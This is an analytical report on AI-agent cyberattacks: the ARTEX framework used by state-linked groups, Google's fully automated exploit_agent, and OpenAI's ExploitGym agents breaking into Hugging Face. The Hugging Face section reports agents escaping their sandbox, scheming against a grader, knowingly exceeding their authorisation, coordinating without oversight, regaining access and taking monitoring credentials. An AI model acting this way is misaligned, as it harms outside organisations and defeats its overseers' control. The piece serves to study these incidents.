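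CrowdStrike learned much of this from a mistake by the attackers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that the server controlling the agents intermittently exposed its tools, its target files and transcripts of the agents' work. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. It could also see part of the campaign from the victims' side through Falcon, a sensor it sells that runs on customers' computers. As of early November, no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account.

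### A framework anyone could download

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. ARTEX automates this work. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn the goal into commands and run them. The program has no language model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and several others.

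*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a main agent that directs planner and worker agents. All of these agents share a store of facts, findings and goals, so if a worker finds a password, for example, a planner can send another worker to try it elsewhere. ARTEX therefore comes with an orchestrator, subagents and a form of campaign memory, all of which GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves in 2025.

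A developer who goes by "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorised testing within agreed limits. The FBI found that attackers were using it by August. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign in which attackers had stolen data from financial institutions. Autumn-27 made the code unavailable the next day. The FBI says the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

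The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's campaign begin nine days later, though the group may have downloaded its copy long before. On 13 November, the FBI warned that modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, were still available. YAC News reported in *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) that at least one copy contained a backdoor, which could have given someone else access to the computer of any hacker who installed it.

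In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet. One group can run several consoles, and some may belong to genuine testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. The figure also leaves out consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks the real total is probably much higher.

Microsoft tied ARTEX to another Chinese group, Storm-0940, which attacked customers of the software company ConnectWise. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access in some. CrowdStrike treats that campaign as separate from Vapor Panda's.

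In December, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US officials had connected ARTEX to intrusions at the CIA and FBI. *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (YAC News, 2026) adds the Department of Agriculture and cautions that some of the intrusions are unconfirmed. These breaches shouldn't be counted as Vapor Panda's unless officials name the group. So many groups use ARTEX that finding traces of it in a network is also weak evidence of who broke in.

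### What the agents and the operators did

Vapor Panda's agents broke in, explored the compromised machine, and then moved through the network. They tried several routes at once and changed approach when one failed. In one intrusion described by The Hacker News, they combined two flaws to obtain a role that could send administrative commands to thousands of cloud machines, then recovered an administrator's account. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that only the speed and scale of such attacks were new.

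People directed the agents throughout. The transcripts contain messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and stamped with China's time zone. In some, operators told the agents to write web shells, small programs that let an intruder run commands on a web server. In others, they asked for network administrators' passwords. Trent reports that the operator told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor at a global pharmaceutical company.

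The operators also supplied information the agents could not have found by scanning. In an attack on a Greek government body, an operator gave an agent data exported from a mail server in 2022, including authentication keys that the victim had probably never changed. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes, then used connection details from a sent email to go further. The agent did the hands-on work, but it got in with stolen data that a person knew might still be useful.

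Vapor Panda's campaign is poor evidence for the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, though the warning may be true. The group's operators knew which security product to avoid, what to ask for inside a network and which old files to try. Nobody knows how well the same agents would have done with a novice directing them.

It's also unclear how many people were involved. Trent's headline refers to one operator. CrowdStrike wrote of "a human operator" directing simultaneous attacks, but also said that such tools let "a small team" pursue more targets than it could manually. Several people could have shared one control server, as GTG-1002's operators shared notes.

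ARTEX labels human instructions, so an analyst could count them in the transcripts and compare them with the commands that followed. This could give a better estimate of the agents' share of the work than Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, but it would cover only the transcripts that leaked and miss whatever the operators decided before typing.

#### How fast the agents worked

Meyers told Kapko that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Kapko does not say whether the higher figure covers one intrusion or all of them. If it covers the whole campaign, 200 targets would have received fewer than eight commands an hour each, well below a human hacker's pace. In that case, ARTEX would mainly have helped the group attack more victims at once.

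In a single intrusion, the planner agents took in about 1.4 billion input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Much of this was probably repeated text, because an agent rereads its notes and earlier results at every step. If each step took in 100,000 tokens, for example, the agents would have taken 14,000 steps, which is still far more planning than a person could have supervised closely.

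Other attacks with ARTEX suggest how quickly it can break in. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which reports software flaws to the organisations affected, blamed ARTEX for a September attack on its own network. Bot Mutiny relays the institute's account that an agent acting autonomously used two previously unknown flaws to go from its first foothold to full control of a machine in 12 minutes. Neither figure describes Vapor Panda, and the 12-minute figure covers one machine, not a whole network.

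Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published the day after CrowdStrike's report, advises defenders on what it calls "machine-speed intrusions". Google had said in its September report, as summarised by SiliconANGLE, that it had not seen attackers deploy a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. Vapor Panda's campaign doesn't contradict that, because its operators kept giving instructions.

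### Organisations targeted and organisations breached

CrowdStrike's figures for the campaign's success differ by a factor of about 15, depending on what it was counting.

| What CrowdStrike counted | Number | Approximate share of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | More than 200 | All |
| Confirmed activity inside the network after entry | 9 | Under 5 percent |
| Further organisations where the group tried passwords or searched for credentials | At least 12 | 6 percent |
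| Breach confirmed, or indicated with moderate confidence | About 140 | 70 percent |

The best-supported count is nine organisations where the group installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY and then explored the network. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike also found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely breach of a third, and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East. The notable targets include a European country's presidency and prime minister's office, but the press accounts do not establish that the group got into either.

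The figure of 140 comes from Kapko. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets were either confirmed breaches or showed enough evidence for moderate confidence that a breach had occurred. Kapko's headline describes all 140 organisations as compromised, which is too strong because the article does not say how many of the breaches CrowdStrike had confirmed.

The gap between nine and 140 may partly reflect how far the intruders went. A group that leaves a web shell on a server has breached the organisation, even if it never returns to explore the network. Meyers described this kind of mass operation, in which attackers break in with little effort and leave a web shell behind.

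The rest of the gap depends on the quality of the evidence, which Kapko does not describe. If CrowdStrike relied partly on what the agents reported in their transcripts, its count of nine could be too high, because agents sometimes report success they haven't had, as GTG-1002's did. The count could also easily be too low, because CrowdStrike sees best where its sensor is installed, and at least one operator was steering the agents towards computers without it.

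For the same reason, the campaign doesn't show that agents had become more successful since 2025. GTG-1002 got into a handful of about 30 targets. Vapor Panda's success rate was lower than GTG-1002's if only the nine are counted, but several times higher if the count is 140. Whichever count is right, Vapor Panda attacked far more organisations in a short time.

### DeepSeek and the unidentified second model

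Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek. It also used a second model, paid for by subscription, that CrowdStrike could not identify. The published accounts do not explain how the group divided the work between the two models. It might have saved the second model for difficult planning, used it when DeepSeek refused a request or got stuck, or been trying out alternatives.

Many ARTEX users chose DeepSeek. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' servers that researchers examined, led by the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributes this to a balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of noticeable safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, but Vapor Panda's results suggest they were good enough for known techniques against poorly maintained systems.

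DeepSeek is an open-weight model, so Vapor Panda may have run it on its own hardware or used it through a hosting service, perhaps the developer's own. A hosting service could have read the agents' requests and closed the account, but no outside company could have done either if the group ran the model itself. It is unclear from the press accounts which it did. Processing 1.4 billion input tokens for one intrusion would have required either a paid service or substantial hardware.

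Other attackers have used ARTEX with closed models. Bot Mutiny reports that the person who attacked South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude agents and left Claude Code session histories in a folder open to the internet.

### Other frameworks in circulation

By May 2026, Google had found a suspected Chinese group assembling something similar. The group aimed two public tools, Hexstrike and Strix, at a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. It connected Hexstrike to Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts, how they relate and when they were true, so the agent could keep an up-to-date picture of the target's exposed systems and use it to choose the next tool. Strix divided the search for flaws among several agents and checked whether the flaws were real. Google thought this combination could extend the search with little human oversight, but it did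 not report that the group broke into either target. The case is evidence of automated scouting and testing with a lasting memory, which is a narrower job than Vapor Panda gave its agents.

Chinese-linked hackers also use a platform called CyberStrikeAI. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) discusses it together with ARTEX, drawing on research by CrowdStrike and the Russian security firm Kaspersky. Defenders who learn to recognise one framework's traces will therefore still face hackers who use another.

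One group's failure to build its own attack framework shows why public ones matter. According to SiliconANGLE, a suspected Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion. The group tried to build the system but did not succeed, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. If the group had downloaded ARTEX instead, it would not have needed to ask a monitored model for help with the design.

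CrowdStrike recorded about 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of October left when Meyers spoke to Kapko. Public frameworks may explain part of the increase. But two months is little data, and CrowdStrike probably also got better at recognising ARTEX after studying the South Korean case.

### Who could have stopped the campaign

After Anthropic's bans, GTG-1002 would have had to connect its scaffolding to another model. ARTEX already supports many models, so its users can skip much of that work. If the provider of Vapor Panda's second model had banned the group, the agents could presumably have continued on DeepSeek alone. That provider would also have seen only the requests sent to its own model, which might have looked like ordinary penetration testing. Neither DeepSeek nor Autumn-27 can recall copies of the model files or ARTEX that people have already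 downloaded.

Changing models still has drawbacks, because the new one may be worse at planning, refuse different requests or misinterpret instructions written for its predecessor. ARTEX makes it easier to recover from losing a model, but there is no public evidence that Vapor Panda ever had to switch because of a ban.

Bans from closed models have also become easier to get around. In its May report, Google describes hackers who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and keep switching to new accounts. Others buy anonymous access through intermediaries. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, can receive a new Gemini access key from its control server. Cancelling one key cut PROMPTFLUX off from the model, but PROMPTSPY's operators can replace a cancelled key without reinstalling the malware, if they can get another.

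The campaign had other weak points. The agents took their tasks from a control server, so seizing it would have interrupted them, at least until the operators installed ARTEX somewhere else. Victims could also remove the backdoors and change old keys, but each victim has to discover the intrusion and clean its own network, whereas a provider can ban many accounts at once.

Without a central provider, investigators also have less evidence. If the control server had been properly secured, CrowdStrike might have found the backdoors without learning that agents had planted them or what the operators had told the agents to do.

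### How long the group stayed inside

CrowdStrike first saw the campaign on 17 October and published its report on 29 October, so it could have watched any one break-in for at most 12 days. The campaign was still active when Kapko wrote about it on 30 October, which was too early for anyone to know whether the group would still have access in the spring.

The backdoors show that Vapor Panda wanted to be able to return. CrowdStrike calls the group's established mission "access development", which means getting into networks so that someone can use them later. The press accounts don't report how long it kept access to any network, or whether agents or people would use the backdoors afterwards. GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams, and Vapor Panda may do the same.

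Breaking into a network quickly doesn't show that an attacker can stay there undetected, and may even make staying harder. According to the FBI, ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic that can set off alarms, but often reaches its objective before defenders can organise a response. That is fast enough for a thief who wants to copy a database and leave, but a spy who hopes to stay for months could still be discovered when someone reads the alarms the next morning.

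Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts the noisy approach of letting Claude do the hacking with that of SilkParasite, a Chinese group that uses AI to support its espionage and prioritizes staying hidden. The security firm Bitdefender found that SilkParasite builds and tests its own tools and regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names between deployments, which makes its activities harder to connect.

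Investigators would need to return to the victims after several months to learn whether ARTEX's agents can keep access as well as gain it. They would have to find out when the group last used each backdoor, whether it replaced any that defenders had removed, and whether a message labelled "human instruction" had told the agents to do so.

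## The exploit_agent attacks, reported as fully automated

On 16 November 2026 Google described a system it calls exploit_agent. Unlike Vapor Panda's agents, whose operators kept giving them instructions during the attacks, it could break in without any. It compared software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack, and used it on systems that had not yet been updated. The case shows agents going from finding a flaw to using it without needing anyone to operate them, but it is not evidence of what states are doing. Google's report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, names no group or state behind the system, and the attackers may well have been ordinary criminals.

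As of September, Google had not seen this. In April, Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, thought that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). The exploit that Google reported in May, which AI had probably helped to develop, still needed a human attacker to use it, and Google thinks it may have intervened before anyone did.

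### From a patch to a break-in

When a developer fixes a security flaw, it publishes a new version of the software. Anyone with both versions can see which lines changed, and the change often reveals where the flaw was. Systems still running the old version have that flaw. Skilled hackers have long found flaws this way by hand and tried to attack before the systems' owners update. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said a patch "only protects you once you've installed it".

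exploit_agent automated the attacker's side of the race. It linked several agents, which used both leading commercial models and models hosted locally, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The agents continuously compared versions of widely used software. When a fix appeared, they inferred the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. Information Age reports that the system could launch an attack without asking for approval or waiting for further instructions.

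The designers of exploit_agent connected the search for flaws directly to the attack. GTG-1002's agents had to stop between those steps until a human approved the break-in, and GTG-10007's search ended in the group's own lab.

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, told Information Age that this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate all three steps of finding the flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to get into organisations. Google had also looked at an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. Those attackers used models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, and went after hundreds of organisations. exploit_agent, by contrast, apparently found the flaws itself.

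Google doesn't claim full automation for the other tools in its report. Attackers used one public framework, CAIRN, in intrusions whose targets included the US aerospace sector, and a tool based on another, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia. In a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, Google describes attackers using such frameworks for separate phases and specific tasks during an intrusion. This is closer to what Vapor Panda did with ARTEX. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, rightly limits the claim of full automation to one framework.

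### What the exposed server held

Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a server exposed to the internet. CrowdStrike had learned about Vapor Panda's agents through a similar mistake. The exploit_agent server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script deleted web shells left by other hackers, so its author evidently expected to find rivals on the same machines. Rivals would be somewhat more likely on poorly maintained websites than on a target that a spy had picked carefully.

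The evidence about who wrote and ran the system is weak. The code contained comments in Russian, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. (An access key is a code that lets software use a paid model.) Google concluded only that a Russian speaker may have "developed and/or operated" the system, in Information Age's wording. Comments are better evidence of who wrote a program than of who ran it. They may not even be a person's own words, since a coding model usually writes comments in the language its user prefers. Most Russian-speaking hackers also do not work for the Russian state.

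Victim data and activity records on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, notes that Google did not name the organisations or confirm that the attackers had got into all of them.

Google also did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. Vanderlee spoke of attackers gaining access to organisations, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also treats the attacks as real rather than a test. Costello, more cautiously, referred to an "attempted break-in". The stolen data shows that at least one break-in succeeded, but the same server held password-guessing scripts, which a person could have used to get that data without exploit_agent. To settle whether exploit_agent was responsible, Google would have to publish logs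 that connect one of the system's exploits to a particular theft.

Investigators can sometimes produce such counts. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* summarises what the security firm Cisco Talos found on another attacker's open server, where more than 200 of the 6,360 files showed strong signs of AI help. The logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems. Against one type of hosting software, the attackers ran commands on 24 of 13,028 machines, or about 0.2 percent, and the successful break-ins used old flaws that already had patches. exploit_agent's success rate could have been much higher, because it was built to attack soon after a patch, when more systems are still vulnerable. It could also have been lower, because the agents had to write new exploits instead of reusing ones known to work.

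### Where the humans were

Otto describes an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence Otto quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The scripts on the server were meant for use after the break-in. Otto's description is right if the agents launched those scripts themselves, but if a person logged in and ran them, the automation ended once the attackers were inside. Lazzaroni's description of "limited" human intervention would fit either case.

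People certainly did some of the work in two of the seven jobs in a campaign. They built exploit_agent, perhaps with a model's help, and supplied the models. The request for access keys in the configuration file shows that the system relied on its user for accounts with commercial providers. Google found elsewhere that criminals steal and resell access to paid AI services, and that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. exploit_agent's user may have obtained keys this way, but no evidence of this has been reported. If the providers had cancelled the keys, the locally hosted models could have kept the system running, though perhaps less well.

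It is harder to tell whether a person or the system chose the targets. A system that attacks any website with an outdated program should find victims all over the world. Lazzaroni mentions that Google found analyses of Spectra, an add-on for the website software WordPress, which people use in many countries. A cluster of French media, entertainment and education sites therefore suggests that a person gave the system a list, or at least told it where to look. Google thought the operator was particularly interested in these sites. But someone could also have aimed only the accompanying scripts at France by hand, or the system could have attacked a program that happens to be popular with French publishers.

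Nobody approved individual attacks. Whoever switched the system on accepted the risk of all of them in advance, much as GTG-20006's operators did when they scheduled the copying of victims' files. That decision is easier for someone attacking websites in bulk than for an intelligence service, because a failed attempt on one site does the attacker almost no harm and doesn't affect the attempts on others.

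Because a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little, there is also less need for a human to check results. Earlier AI attacks often needed skilled hackers to guide the models or fix their mistakes, according to a *Politico* passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post. exploit_agent could make mistakes and carry on. Google found that some AI-written exploits fail, and sometimes most do. After developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Trying each one by hand would waste a lot of time, but an unattended system can try them all and keep the ones that work.

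It is unclear who, if anyone, used the stolen data. Otto and Matthews report no ransom demand, sale or leak, so a person may still have had to decide what to do with it. They also report no attempt by the system to move to another server or replace anything it had lost. The phrase "without a human in the loop" therefore fairly describes the path from a patch to an attempted break-in, but is too broad for the whole operation.

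Taking the human out of that path didn't necessarily make the attacks more harmful, either. Four days after Google's report, the security firm SOCRadar described a French-speaking attacker who typed 1,801 orders to an AI agent in nine days. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* reports that this person had trouble finding the agent's output files but still stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. On the published evidence, this constantly supervised agent did more damage than exploit_agent, although SOCRadar could count the thefts and Google has given no figure for exploit_agent.

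### Speed in place of stealth

exploit_agent's users gained speed at the price of stealth. Google found that autonomous hacking tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion from campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The agents they studied used standard tools but left distinctive signs of how they operated.

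ARTEX is an example of where the noise comes from. According to Lazzaroni, Mandiant observed it producing 27 events in 23 seconds while testing what it was allowed to do in an Amazon cloud account. A careful human intruder would try to work out which permissions the stolen account probably had, and test one or two. An agent can test everything because each attempt takes so little effort. But every attempt may leave an entry in the victim's log, and the speed is unusual because few employees try more than one permission a second.

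Not taking time to hide can make sense for an attacker racing against a patch, because targets disappear as owners install the update. Many small websites also have nobody reading the logs. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. Otto also cites a rise in exploited zero-days, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but exploit_agent's patch comparisons can't account for that rise, since a zero-day has no patch to compare.

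The noise may also be partly a choice. People who don't mind being caught on any one website have no reason to make their agents quiet, so exploit_agent is weak evidence about how quiet an agent could be. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect, but it also sells a product to defend against them, which it promoted the same day in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

The task was well suited to full automation. Each attempt began with a published patch and could end soon afterwards, when the exploit worked or failed. No attempt depended on the one before, so the agents did not have to remember a long history, and a mistake in one attempt did not affect the next. At the 0.2 percent success rate in the Talos logs, an attacker who tries 10,000 systems gets into about 20, but a spy who needs one particular ministry and has only that method would have a 1 in 500 chance.

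A spy's work also continues after getting in. The *Cyber Threat Overview* (2026) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, describes suspected state hackers continuously trying to collect intelligence from diplomatic networks they have already compromised. An intruder with a 1 percent chance of being noticed each day has only about a 16 percent chance of going unnoticed for six months. A spy also has to decide what to look for next, and sometimes has to do nothing for weeks because an administrator has become suspicious.

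Costello told Information Age that well-resourced state hackers still had an "edge" in long, targeted operations of this kind. The exploit_agent attacks don't test that opinion, because none of the reported tasks required the agents to stay hidden in a victim's network.

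## The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face

In all the attacks described so far, somebody intended to break in, even if they only switched on exploit_agent and left it running. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had given them practice hacking tasks to measure their ability. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though news reports often describe a single agent.

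### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent that succeeds can read a secret string, called a flag, and submits it as proof. Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it got in any other way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

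About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave an attacker no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and many tried the internal server they installed software from. One discovered that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folder names, so it used a name to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages this way. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

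The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. When a run was about to end, they passed on their notes. They used the message board as a memory for the campaign, and some acted as orchestrators, although nobody had built a memory system or an orchestrator for them.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flags, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would read their logs and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Their attempts to fool this grader led to the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not set up any such check.

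### The break-in

On 8 July agents found a way onto the internet through the software server. The next day one of them noticed that a restricted dataset on Hugging Face contained records of another model attempting similar tasks. It asked on the message board whether anyone had login credentials. On 10 July a second agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted some of the company's own credentials from a Hugging Face server.

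Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. METR looked at 533 agents already active on the board and found that over 90 percent took part. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

The intruders eventually ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and obtained credentials for cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system. They also staged parts of the attack from an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered its public models and datasets.

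Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. By then there was much less activity, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at around 01:30 on Sunday. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged it. Investigators then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

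On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out "end to end". The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Its investigators could evidently tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not that nobody had ordered it.

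OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert warned OpenAI of strange activity in its research systems. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

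OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents getting onto the internet. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the software server, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the server, blocked the route they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within a day.

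### Explanations and disagreements

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. For example, it had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

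The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for shortcuts, but not why they continued when they knew they were exceeding their authorization. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some saw no way to do so, though they didn't look for one.

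OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. METR sampled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60 percent mainly wanted to learn about the grading, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Learning how the grading worked could help all the agents, whereas a stolen solution would have helped an agent with its own task. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. METR's account therefore suggests that the agents were more willing to work for a shared project that no human had set up.

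METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, or their reasoning look more innocent. They also agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the explanation.

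SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack combined familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy, and that it relied heavily on exposed credentials. This seems right about Hugging Face, although OpenAI's later report shows that the agents also discovered several previously unknown flaws in the software server. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* focuses more on how the system pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which would be a problem even if every technique had been familiar.

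OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In tests after the incident, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made them.

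Other companies' models behave in related ways. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other developers' agents. OpenAI says all current frontier models sometimes earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend, such as stealing a solution or manipulating the grading system.

### The lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of building AI agents with too few safeguards and too little monitoring to keep users safe (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

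That reply doesn't address whether the monitoring was good enough. OpenAI's own account is useful to the state. In it, OpenAI describes the June alert after which staff let the run continue, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. The complaint also cites a state law, in force since January, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls this suit "completely without merit".

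The computer crime claim is that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's systems. This may be hard to prove, because OpenAI says it did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. But the January law could make OpenAI liable for something its agents did without its knowledge. A verdict against OpenAI would therefore not show whether it had lost control of its agents.

### Goals, computing power and recovery

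In the state campaigns, people decided whom to attack, or at least where the agents should look. OpenAI gave its agents the overall goal of passing a hacking test, but the agents themselves picked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments looked there for a connection to the test's targets, and seems to have lost interest when it found none. A spy would probably have valued the access even without such a connection.

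OpenAI also supplied the models and the computers they ran on, as the operators of a state campaign would. The agents obtained most of the rest themselves, including internet access, stolen credentials and outside machines on which they could run commands, whereas GTG-1002's operators had arranged their agents' connections and tools. OpenAI does not report that its agents copied a model's files or ran a model on any of the machines they had taken over. They could run scripts on those machines, but still depended on OpenAI for the computing power to run the models.

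It is harder to say whether the agents tried to continue after discovery, because few seem to have realised they had been discovered. When Hugging Face cut off access, one remaining agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. METR does not describe an organised attempt to get back in.

Agents regained access twice inside OpenAI's own systems. In July, the company rebuilt the software server, which erased the agents' old messages, but newly launched agents soon found another way onto the internet and created a new message board. The research model may have learned to do this in training, because OpenAI had trained it while an earlier board was in use. Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator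 access.

Both episodes show that agents could recover lost access without human help. But a hacking group such as Volt Typhoon knows that it has lost its servers and sets out to replace them, whereas the agents of 8 July were new runs that tried similar things, and those of 19 July came across something useful while working on a test. OpenAI reports no attempt by any agent to prevent a shutdown, although on 19 July some obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

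### Whether this was rogue AI

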